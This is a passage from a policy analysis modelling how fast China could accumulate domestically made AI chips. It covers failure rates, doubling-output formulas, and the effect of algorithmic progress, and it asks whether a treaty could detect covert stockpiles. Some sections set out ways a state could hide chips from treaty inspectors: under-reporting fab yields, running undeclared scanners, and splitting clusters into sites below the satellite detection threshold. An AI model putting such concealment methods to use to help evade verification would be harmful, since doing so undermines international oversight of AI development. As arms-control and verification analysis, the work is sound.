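| Middle | 7% | 70% | 48% |
| High | 20% | 33% | 11% |

The low rate has the most support because it is close to the rates for GPU faults on Meta's 32,000-GPU job (3.3%) and failures among Titan's replacement GPUs (3.8%), and to the university cluster's upper limit (3.7%). Permanent losses at a well-run American data centre could be lower still, since some of Meta's faults were surely repairable. But these are Nvidia chips with vendor support, and Meta's figures provide little evidence about chips beyond their first few years. Titan's failure rate was even lower than this before its resistors corroded.

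The middle rate of 7% is a judgement. It is about twice the low rate, to allow for inexperienced manufacturers, new Chinese memory and a shortage of spares. No measurement of Ascend chips supports 7% over 5% or 10%. A few years of replacement records from a large Ascend cluster would be enough to correct the estimate.

Titan's remaining original GPUs failed at the high rate of 20%, but Titan was one machine with one defective part. A similar defect in an Ascend board would probably affect one generation of chips rather than the whole stock every year, so 20% is almost certainly too high as a permanent average for the owner's stock.

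## How many years would it take to accumulate a frontier-scale cluster?

On the middle of the three output paths, China's stock of all-domestic AI chips would reach 150,000 H100e in early 2034 and 1 million in mid-2036. The high path reaches each mark three years sooner and the low path three years later. On the middle path, more than half of the wait for either mark comes before a fab finishes its first all-domestic AI chip.

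### Year by year

The stock at the end of a year is the chips that survived from the year before plus the chips made during the year. Suppose a country makes 120,000 H100e a year, roughly what Huawei would make in 2026 with Chinese HBM if Epoch's estimate is right, and 15% of its stock stops working every year. This loss rate is deliberately high, about double the 7% middle rate for physical failure, to make the effect of losses easy to see.

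| Year | Made, flat output | Stock, flat output | Made, doubling output | Stock, doubling output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 120,000 | 222,000 | 240,000 | 342,000 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 309,000 | 480,000 | 771,000 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 382,000 | 960,000 | 1,615,000 |
| 5 | 120,000 | 445,000 | 1,920,000 | 3,293,000 |

If output stays flat, the stock grows more slowly every year. It reaches about 642,000 H100e after ten years and 769,000 after twenty. It can never pass 800,000, because at that size the 15% lost each year equals a full year's production of 120,000.

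With doubling output, the stock passes 1 million during the fourth year, and the failures of older chips soon make little difference.

### The same sum as a formula

The table is crude because it adds each year's chips in one batch at the end of the year. A formula can treat production and failure as continuous. Let $P$ be the rate of production on the first day, in H100e a year, $g$ the growth rate and $d$ the loss rate. At a time $s$ after the start, the fabs are producing at a rate of $Pe^{gs}$. By a later time $t$, the fraction of those chips still working is $e^{-d(t-s)}$. Adding up everything made between the start and $t$ gives the stock:

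$$S(t) = \int_0^t P e^{gs}\, e^{-d(t-s)}\, ds = P\,\frac{e^{gt} - e^{-dt}}{g + d}.$$

For output that doubles every year, $g$ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. For 15% losses, $d$ is 0.15. (Strictly, a continuous rate of 0.15 removes about 14% of a batch in a year, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

If output doesn't grow, $g$ is zero and the formula becomes

$$S(t) = \frac{P}{d}\left(1 - e^{-dt}\right).$$

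The exponential term shrinks towards zero, so the stock levels off at $P/d$. With 120,000 H100e a year and 15% annual losses, that ceiling is 800,000 H100e, as in the table. The stock gets halfway there in 4.6 years, and a larger $P$ raises the ceiling without shortening that time.

If annual supply doesn't grow, whether the stock ever reaches 1 million depends on the loss rate. With 120,000 added a year and 7% lost, the stock passes 1 million after about 12.5 years and levels off at 1.7 million. With 20% lost, it levels off at 600,000.

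If a country starts producing at a rate of 120,000 H100e a year, doubles that rate yearly, and has 15% losses, it accumulates 150,000 after about 0.9 years and 1 million after about 2.9. These times are shorter than those in the table because $P$ here is the production rate on the first day. A fab that starts at a rate of 120,000 a year and doubles it within twelve months makes about 173,000 in its first year.

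An all-domestic line would probably start much smaller. If it starts at 5,000 H100e a year, another assumed figure, the stock reaches 150,000 H100e after about 4.7 years and 1 million after about 7.4. That starting rate takes only about 400 logic wafers a year at the 12 H100e per wafer used earlier, plus the memory wafers to go with them.

So starting with a twenty-fourth of the output delays the million by only four and a half years. Once the stock is much larger than the first year's output, the $e^{-dt}$ term is negligible and the time to reach a stock $S$ is approximately

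$$t \approx \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\frac{S\,(g+d)}{P}.$$

Each tenfold cut in starting output therefore adds $\ln(10)/g$ years, which is about 3.3 years if output doubles yearly, 2.1 if it triples, and 5.7 if it grows by half. The rule is less accurate when the target is close to the first year's output. With yearly doubling, starting at 5,000 instead of 120,000 delays the 150,000 mark by 3.7 years, while the rule gives 4.6.

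### Calendar dates for the three paths

The three all-domestic paths differ only in the year of first output. The dates assume that each path produces 50,000 H100e in its first year, starting at a rate of about 35,000 a year that doubles yearly. They also assume that 7% of the stock fails each year and that every finished chip goes into the stock. For comparison, the table includes a path on which Chinese fabs keep using their foreign tools.

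| Path | First output | 10,000 H100e | 150,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-domestic, high | 2029 | spring 2029 | early 2031 | mid-2033 |
| All-domestic, middle | 2032 | spring 2032 | early 2034 | mid-2036 |
| All-domestic, low | 2035 | spring 2035 | early 2037 | mid-2039 |
| Foreign tools, Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2026 | early 2027 | late 2028 |

On each all-domestic path, the chip stock passes 10,000 H100e about three months after production starts, 150,000 after 2.1 years and 1 million after 4.5 years. These times are more precise than the inputs justify, since a real pilot line starts and stops while engineers fix it.

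The later dates for the middle and low paths assume that output keeps doubling after 2035, where the earlier forecast ended. That growth would require a modest number of scanners. In the year the stock passes 1 million, the fabs make about 800,000 H100e. Printing both the logic and the memory for that many chips would take about 17 scanners at the middling rate in the earlier calculation, or about 64 at the poor rate. Aishengna plans to build roughly 20 in 2027 alone.

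It is harder to say when the first scanner will be good enough for this work. Tom's Hardware reports that the first buyers will use this year's machines to validate their production lines rather than make chips in volume. If the first all-domestic chip arrives a year late, every date on that path will be a year later.

Two adjustments from earlier sections lengthen the timeline slightly. With a target of 150,000 H100e, producing the spare chips takes at most three extra months. Raising the target to about 195,000 H100e, to allow for the weaker performance of Chinese chips in training, adds about four months.

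### Training before the stock is complete

A developer could start training on the first few thousand chips and add more as the fabs finish them, rather than wait for all 150,000 H100e. Its total computation at any time would then be the sum of what each chip had done since it was added.

On the same assumptions as before, one of the largest training runs of 2025 would need 40,000 H100e running for a year. Integrating the stock formula for the middle path shows that chips used as they arrived could complete this much computing after 1.3 years, in spring 2033, when the stock would be only about 71,000 H100e. A developer who waited for 150,000 H100e and then trained for 98 days would finish about a year later, in spring 2034.

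| Total computation | Time after first output |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (lowest proposed ban) | 25 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest runs of 2025) | 1.3 years |
| 10^27 FLOP (highest proposed ban) | 1.75 years |

These are lower limits because they assume that every chip joins the run the day it leaves the packaging plant and that the developer uses the chips for nothing else. The developer would also have to settle the model's design at the start, when it had few chips for experiments, and then train the model for more than a year. Most developers would rather wait for more chips and train a better model. Still, a state in a hurry could reach a given amount of computation sooner than the dates for its chip stock suggest.

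### Which inputs matter most

The table below varies one input at a time on the middle path and shows how many years apart the dates are at the low and high ends of that input's range. All the ranges are assumed.

| Input | Values compared | Difference at 150,000 H100e | Difference at 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of first output | 2029 and 2035 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Share of output diverted | 100% and 10% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
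| Yearly growth | threefold and 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| First-year output | 100,000 and 25,000 H100e | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Loss rate | 3% and 20% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The year of first output matters most at both marks. The loss rate matters least, so the lack of a published rate for Ascend chips adds little uncertainty. To have 1 million H100e working, the fabs have to make 1.09 million in total at 7% losses and 1.26 million at 20%. By then they are adding hundreds of thousands a year, so they make up the difference in under three months. Even GATE's 30% loss rate, which is probably too high, would delay reaching 1 million by only about four months.

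Losses matter so little because the stock is young. When output doubles every year, the average working chip is about 1.3 years old, and few chips have had time to fail. If production stopped growing, the stock would age and the loss rate would matter much more.

Growth in annual output has little effect on the time needed to reach 150,000 H100e, because the stock gets there in about two years, before different growth rates produce very different totals. It matters far more at 1 million, and the range in the table leaves out the slowest cases. If output grew by only 25% a year, the stock would take 8.8 years to reach 1 million instead of 4.5. With no growth, output of 50,000 H100e a year and annual losses of 7% would limit the stock to about 714,000, so it would never reach 1 million, though it would still pass 150,000 after 3.4 years.

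Some evidence supports doubling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make nearly twice as many in 2026. An all-domestic line would lack the foreign tools and stockpiled parts behind that growth, but it could copy methods that SMIC and CXMT have already worked out.

Even if output on the middle path doubled for only three years and then stopped growing, the stock would reach 1 million H100e in late 2037, less than a year and a half later than if output had kept doubling. The stock would be about 330,000 H100e after those three years and would then gain roughly 280,000 a year before losses.

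Several unfavorable values together can add more years than the table suggests, because slow growth lengthens every other delay. If output grew by 50% a year and the state diverted only a tenth of it, the stock would take almost 12 years from first output to reach 1 million.

### Diverting part of the output

The dates so far assume that every all-domestic chip goes into one stockpile. If China joined a treaty and wanted to cheat, it would have to keep supplying declared users and could hide only a share of its output.

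*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes several ways to do this. A fab could declare all its machines but report fewer chips than it made. In the earlier example, a fab that achieves a 35% yield and reports 25% can hide 29% of its good dies. A fab could also run undeclared machines. Two hidden scanners alongside 18 declared ones would provide a tenth of the output if all 20 worked equally fast. A state could build a fab in secret and divert all its output, though Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can do this for frontier AI chips today.

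If a state diverts a constant share of output, the hidden stock is the same share of the total stock. In the formula, this has the same effect as reducing $P$. The table gives dates for the middle path.

| Share diverted (assumed) | 150,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All | early 2034 | mid-2036 |
| Half | late 2034 | mid-2037 |
| A quarter | late 2035 | mid-2038 |
| A tenth | early 2037 | late 2039 |

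As long as output keeps doubling, each halving of the diverted share adds about a year. Strict inspections that held diversion to a tenth would therefore delay a hidden cluster of 1 million H100e by a little over three years, compared with diverting all output. By late 2039, the fabs in the last row would be producing more than 7 million H100e a year, most of it for declared users. If total output instead stayed at 50,000 H100e a year, diverting a tenth would never accumulate more than about 71,000.

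The state would also have to divert memory and packaging in proportion to the logic dies it hid. Memory is the scarcest part, so a fab that hid 29% of its good logic dies would gain little unless the memory maker could hide a similar share. Slower memory might be easier to divert because CXMT makes so much of it for phones and servers, but chips built with it would be weaker at training.

A state could also hide chips that already exist. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to track AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment on the project's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hold 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when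 the deal started, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The reader puts the median at 1.5 million H100e, which implies a world stock of more than 100 million H100e.

To include chips hidden at the start, the formula needs one more term:

$$S(t) = S_0\, e^{-dt} + P\,\frac{e^{gt} - e^{-dt}}{g + d},$$

where $S_0$ is the hidden stock on the day the treaty begins. If $S_0$ is 1.5 million, the owner is above the 1 million mark from the first day. At 7% losses and with no new chips at all, it stays there for almost six years.

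A small supply of all-domestic chips would then be enough to maintain the stock. Replacing 7% of a million H100e each year takes 70,000, which all-domestic production would exceed in its second year on any of the paths. If a treaty missed a large stock at the start, all-domestic chips would therefore become a concern much sooner than the accumulation dates suggest. The 1.5 million figure calls for caution, however, because it assumes a competent Chinese diversion effort and, according to a reply in the same discussion, makes no allowance for the chance of detection.

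### The faster path with foreign tools

If Chinese chipmakers keep their ASML scanners, they don't have to wait for first output. The last row of the table of dates uses Epoch's estimates for Huawei alone, which start at about 120,000 H100e with Chinese HBM in 2026 and almost triple each year to about 1 million in 2028. With 7% losses, the stock passes 150,000 in early 2027 and 1 million in about September 2028. That is nearly five years earlier than on the high all-domestic path and almost eight years earlier than on the middle one.

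The early part of the path is doubtful because Epoch's estimate requires more HBM than CXMT seems to be making, and most of this year's 950DTs, the chips that use it, were due only in the fourth quarter. If the whole increase came a year late, the stock would reach 1 million H100e in late 2029, still well before any all-domestic stock would. Counting the other Chinese chip designers would bring the dates forward, to about the end of 2026 for 150,000 H100e and spring 2028 for 1 million.

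These figures exclude the 950PR, the version with slower memory. Including it raises the 2026 figure to about 500,000 H100e. Even if production never grew beyond that rate, the stock would pass 150,000 within four months and 1 million in a little over two years. However, most of the chips would be poorly suited to training.

The foreign-tools path could also slow down. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to stop ASML from servicing the scanners it has already sold to China. The formula can represent the resulting fall in output as negative growth. Suppose Huawei started at 500,000 H100e a year and then lost a fifth of its output every year as scanners broke down, a rate assumed for illustration. The stock would still pass 1 million H100e after about three years, then peak at around 1.3 million after seven or eight. If Huawei started at 120,000 H100e a year, which counts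 only chips with Chinese HBM, the stock would pass 150,000 after a year and a half but peak at only about 320,000.

If Fedasiuk and Torres are right that the scanners bought in 2024 alone could print far more wafers than Huawei needs, a servicing ban would affect AI chips less than other chips, because chipmakers could use their most reliable scanners for AI chips and take spare parts from the rest.

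Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers also brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. A covert project would have to gather these chips from many owners. If it did, even a 20% annual loss rate would leave more than 150,000 H100e working until about 2033, two years after all-domestic chips first reach that number on the high path.

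## Would a stock of that size be decisive or marginal?

A Chinese stock of 150,000 H100e would hardly matter if other countries kept building AI clusters at today's pace, but if a treaty had stopped them, it could be the largest stock in the world that its owner was free to use for any purpose. Better estimates of Chinese output therefore can't settle on their own whether the stock would be decisive.

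### If nobody else stops

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100e. Some had not yet been installed. About 16 million H100e were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

A stock of 150,000 H100e is less than 1% of the 20 million, and 1 million H100e is 5%. The next table compares both amounts with the computing power that individual developers used. Most of the developer figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

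| Stock | H100e |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 103,000 |
| **Lower mark** | **150,000** |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 386,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), end of 2025 | 615,000 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, end of 2025 | 996,000 |
| **Upper mark** | **1,000,000** |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 |
| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1,583,000 |
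| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 |

These comparisons overstate the relative size of an all-domestic stock, because on the middle path it would reach the upper mark only in 2036, when the world's stock will probably be much larger. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate through 2026, the world will have roughly 53 million H100e by the end of the year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make nearly 100 million in 2028. If Nvidia's output then stopped growing and 7% of its chips failed each year, a Chinese stock of 1 million H100e in mid-2036 would be less than 0.2% as large as the stock of Nvidia chips made since 2028 and still working.

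Huawei's annual output is also far below Nvidia's. Its 880,000 H100e in 2026 is under 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. With only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. Even the optimistic estimate of 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 is only 12–18% of Nvidia's expected 2028 output. Huawei's share of memory bandwidth with Chinese HBM would be somewhat higher, rising from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

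CFR claims that even if Huawei's production grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's. That doesn't fit Epoch's totals, since a hundred times 880,000 H100e is 88 million, almost four times Nvidia's output this year. The claim works only if the starting point is the 120,000 H100e with Chinese HBM. Either way, Huawei would stay far behind at any plausible growth rate.

China has more computing power than its own fabs have supplied. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

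### If everyone else stops

Under the MIRI draft treaty, owners of the world's declared chips could not use them for a training run above 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 150,000 H100e could pass that limit in hours and finish a run 500 times the limit in a little over three months.

A cheater gains less from each hidden chip as the treaty's limit rises. Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher, and large companies could legally reach it sooner than the hidden cluster could.

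The answer also depends on whether a treaty freezes the declared clusters or dismantles them. If it freezes them, the other parties can respond to a violation by switching their own clusters back to training. A site with a million H100e could repeat the largest run of 2025 in about 15 days, so a cheater's lead might last only as long as the others took to discover the violation and decide to respond. If they had scrapped their chips, they would have to rebuild first, and a cheater with 150,000 H100e might stay ahead for years.

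### Better algorithms shrink the target

Both marks come from training runs that used the methods of 2025 and 2026. Better model designs, training methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the factor by which that compute falls each year.

MIRI took its threefold rate from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others. That estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects similar figures, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

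Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold a year, with a very wide range. They combined many tests of AI models into a single measure of ability, which they acknowledge is a simplification. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently. It includes post-training and finds a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The author forecasts 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

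The choice of rate makes an enormous difference after a few years. At threefold a year, the 146,000 H100e behind the lower mark would shrink after three years to

$$\frac{146{,}000}{3^3} \approx 5{,}400 \text{ H100e}.$$

| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100e after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 48,700 | 16,200 | 5,400 |
| 6-fold | 24,300 | 4,100 | 680 |
| 16-fold | 9,100 | 570 | 36 |
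| 60-fold | 2,400 | 41 | fewer than 1 |

The last row can't be right for long, because a single chip doesn't have the memory to train a model of that size. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thinks 60-fold is too high but agrees that threefold is too low. One reason to doubt the 60-fold figure is that newer models may be tuned to do well on the tests used to compare them. Catch-up progress also measures how little compute developers need to repeat what others have already done, so it is weaker evidence about the compute needed for abilities that no model has yet, which are a treaty's main concern.

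Some of the uncertainty is about what is improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, and reports that relaxing a few statistical assumptions can change some estimates almost tenfold.

Fast progress in reducing compute needs would bring the dates forward by less than the table suggests, because it would not shorten the wait for the first working production line. If compute needs fell threefold a year for three years and a treaty then stopped all further progress, the all-domestic stock on the middle path would reach the lower requirement of 5,400 H100e in early 2032, about two months after the first chips. Without that progress, it would reach the original requirement in early 2034.

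A lower target also makes all-domestic chips less important. A developer who needs only 5,400 H100e has no reason to wait for Chinese lithography scanners, because Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought more than 100 times that many chips into China by the end of 2025. If algorithms improve quickly, the most dangerous stock is therefore the existing chips that go undetected when a treaty takes effect.

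### Can a treaty stop the progress?

MIRI's draft also restricts AI research. Inspectors at monitored sites would probably check training runs against a whitelist of algorithms that existed before the agreement and flag anything newer as a violation. MIRI describes its limits as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train superintelligence with pre-treaty methods, and that secret research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough.

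The whitelist only works on runs that inspectors can see. The owner of a hidden cluster could use any method, and MIRI acknowledges that large covert clusters would remain a problem. But the owner would have to discover new methods itself. When research is open, a developer gets most advances from other people's papers and released models, and under a treaty that ended most research there would be few new ones. The hidden programme would then progress only as fast as its own researchers and spare chips allowed, probably well below threefold a year.

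AI that can do research would weaken this protection. MIRI notes that if many people had such systems, research restrictions would be harder to verify. A hidden cluster running them would also need fewer human researchers, so fewer people might reveal it.

### What Ascend clusters achieve in practice

Chinese companies have already trained large models on domestic chips. In June 2026, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) found the claim technically feasible and estimated that the run took about 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit and a fiftieth of the largest runs of 2025. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800, which rules out the newer Ascends and points to something like the older 910B.

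Meituan reported that the run finished without having to go back to an earlier saved version, but nobody outside the company can check this. Meituan hasn't published how long the run took or how much of the chips' speed it used. In tests, LongCat performed on a level with smaller models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The run also didn't use all-domestic chips, since Huawei built the 910B with foreign memory.

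Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that Ascend chips in a large training run reach 30% of their peak speed, the figure Huawei reported for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 of them. They also assume that only 40–75% of the elapsed time goes into useful progress, with the rest lost to failures, restarts and communication delays. Together, the two assumptions give 12–22% of peak, compared with the 40% used for the lower mark. At 12–22%, repeating the largest run of 2025 in 100 days would take roughly 260,000 to 490,000 H100e of Ascend chips. On any of the all-domestic paths, accumulating that many would take about eight to eighteen months longer than accumulating 150,000.

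The low end of that range is more believable. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also compare the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, which is about five times as fast on paper and, in their model, eight to ten times as fast in training. By that estimate, an H100e of Ascend chips would do 50–60% of the training work of an H100e of GB300s, which would raise the lower mark to 240,000–300,000. Neither figure was measured on a large 950DT cluster, because Huawei had not scheduled the chip until the end of 2026.

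The penalty is much smaller for running finished models. A GB300 delivers about three times the output of a 950DT when running the same model, less than the fivefold gap in their specifications. DeepSeek seems to divide its work accordingly. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, its founder reportedly said that it had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Those could handle its current users and much of its post-training, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found no proof that DeepSeek had pre-trained its V4 model on them. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

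Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's largest known site, a campus in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100e of Ascend chips and will reach 141,000 in early 2028, close to the lower mark. The site uses about 2.1 kW per H100e, around twice as much as Nvidia's H100s. It has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

### Experiments and deployment

Before the final training run, developers test model designs and data on smaller models, and many of the tests fail. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's total compute. If the share is a fifth, a programme ending in one of the largest runs of 2025 would occupy 146,000 H100e for about 500 days, compared with 100 for the final run alone. Epoch AI likewise finds that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments.

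A less ambitious programme would need far fewer chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators regard as frontier-class, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them to process each word fragment. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that its pre-training took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did. They calculate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish a run of that size in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). The whole programme, including experiments, would need 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for much of a year.

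That is 25,000 to 50,000 H100e, at most a third of the lower mark. On the middle path, the all-domestic stock would reach that size seven to twelve months after the first chips, by the end of 2032. China could then use chips made without any foreign supplier's help to start developing a model comparable to one of the strongest open models of 2026. Whether that is dangerous depends on the model's abilities. MIRI's limit would forbid the training run, while Aguirre's and Miotti's limits would allow it with registration.

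OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve roughly a billion users, according to Epoch AI. If the same share held for its fleet at the end of the year, around 870,000 H100e were left for research. A secret programme would have no customers to serve, so a hidden stock of 1 million H100e could put more rated capacity into research than OpenAI did then. But at the training performance estimated above, that stock would do about as much work as 500,000 to 600,000 H100e of Nvidia's latest chips.

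Even a small stock could run a finished model on a large scale. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion word fragments a day with its larger V4 model. A stock of 150,000 H100e made up of chips similar to the 950DT could process 60 to 90 trillion. They estimate that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion. The larger stock would be ample for a government's own cyber operations or weapons research, but far too small to run a large part of an economy.

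### The assumption that divides the two cases

Epoch AI and CFR argue that Chinese chips will stay marginal. Both ask whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia while Nvidia keeps growing. In that race, algorithmic progress doesn't help China much, because everyone can use better methods, and the side with a hundred times as many chips benefits more from them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Neither claims that a million H100e would be harmless if everyone else had stopped.

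The argument that a stock of that size would be decisive depends on a treaty having stopped everyone else. MIRI worries that beyond some absolute level of capability, a single AI system could be catastrophic no matter how many chips others own. If reaching that level takes 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, even the lower estimate of the stock is more than enough.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI could become very powerful without additional chips. If AI systems could automate AI research, each improvement in software might speed up the next, and Forethought argues that hardware limits would then be irrelevant. In that case, a hidden cluster would have to be large enough to train and run the first such system, but the size of the chip stock would matter much less after that.

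Without a treaty, this feedback loop would probably favour the companies with the most chips, because they would be likely to start it first. Under a treaty, a cheater could start it first. The loop might stall if testing new ideas requires large experiments, in which case the owner of 150,000 H100e would progress slowly while risking discovery.

The size of the Chinese stock would not matter if superintelligence needed very little compute. A commenter on MIRI's post about its limits thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which one H100 could perform in 27 hours, and concludes that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

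## Could a treaty notice and respond in time?

Inspectors would probably know about an all-domestic chip industry years before it could fill a frontier-scale cluster. The press reported on Aishengna's scanners in July 2026, four and a half years before the all-domestic stock reaches 150,000 H100e even on the high path. Detecting whether some of the finished chips have gone missing and getting two rival governments to agree on a response are much harder.

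### What inspectors could see at the toolmaker and the fab

The earliest place to look is the scanner factory. Aishengna plans to make about 20 machines in 2027, each big enough to need a truck. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty that let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to hide a missile.

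The count would have to be very accurate. At the middling rate calculated earlier, one scanner that prints both logic and memory supports about 47,000 H100e a year, so two scanners missing from the count could support 150,000 H100e in about 1.6 years. If Aishengna has delivered 165 machines by the end of 2034, those two would be just over 1% of the total. But to make chips, their owner would also need coater tracks, etchers, stacking machines and a clean building, which would give inspectors other chances to notice.

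Inspectors can compare a fab's declared capacity with what they find there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends these inspections to uncover undeclared production, but warns that they are expensive and intrusive, put trade secrets at risk and need rare expertise. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, rating fab monitoring with resident inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits as highly feasible within a year.

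At the illustrative yields used earlier, 150,000 H100e takes about 12,000 logic wafers and 97,000 HBM wafers. The logic wafers are less than 2% of SMIC's estimated yearly capacity at 7 nm and below, so an audit could easily miss them. The HBM wafers are more than a quarter of CXMT's yearly HBM production at the 30,000 a month forecast for the end of 2026. Inspectors would have a much better chance of noticing diversion at the HBM lines. That advantage will shrink as CXMT grows, because the same number of wafers would be about 8% of its yearly HBM production at the rate forecast for 2028. A state that settled for slower memory could also avoid the HBM lines.

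A new all-Chinese line would be easier to audit than SMIC's existing fabs because it would start small. If it made 50,000 H100e in its first year, diverting all of them would still fall short of 150,000, and a 10% discrepancy would involve only 5,000.

### Finding the data centres

Hidden chips have to run somewhere, and satellites can usually find a site of 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e, unless its owner conceals it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100e, although they think one that large would be hard to hide.

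A data centre is recognisable mostly by its cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and a 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. An owner could hide the chips in a very large building, where towers are common. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100e looks like the air conditioning of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container.

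The four sites that the satellite image classifier missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Its sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

Sales records narrow the search. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and located the facilities that house 15% of 20.2 million AI chips, but it traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound depends on knowing how many chips exist, so it would not cover chips that a domestic fab left out of its declarations.

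They also point out that inspectors who track all new chips need to search for hidden sites only once, when the treaty begins. If chips from Chinese fabs went unmonitored, inspectors would have to keep searching indefinitely.

### Ascend clusters use more power

Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI has identified, uses about 2.1 kW per H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW for an H100, and Scher and Thiergart estimate 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each. Ascend chips therefore use roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times as much electricity as H100s for the same rated computing power.

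| | H100s | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power for 10,000 H100e | 10–13 MW | 21 MW |
| Power for 150,000 H100e | 150–195 MW | 315 MW |
| Power for 1 million H100e | 1–1.3 GW | 2.1 GW |
| 10 MW sites needed for 150,000 H100e | 15–20 | 32 |

A single 315 MW site would use about as much electricity as 290,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues note that transmission lines to sites with very high power use are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would show up in satellite images too. They also suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, in case someone has secretly converted one to house an AI cluster.

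A careful owner would split the cluster. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 MW, and then train one model across many such sites. They give a 30% cost increase as an example of a penalty a state would accept. An Ascend site of equal computing power would need about 10.5 MW, just above the size at which the classifier found every site. To stay below 10 MW, the owner would need 32 sites for 150,000 H100e, and each site adds builders, technicians and suppliers who might talk.

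Power is still an unreliable clue. A state can generate electricity off the grid, and Scher and Thiergart think it could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts, though not easily. They also cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that pace, an Ascend successor would match the H100's efficiency in about a year and a half. Chinese chips will probably improve more slowly while their makers lack EUV machines.

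### A supply chain built in the open

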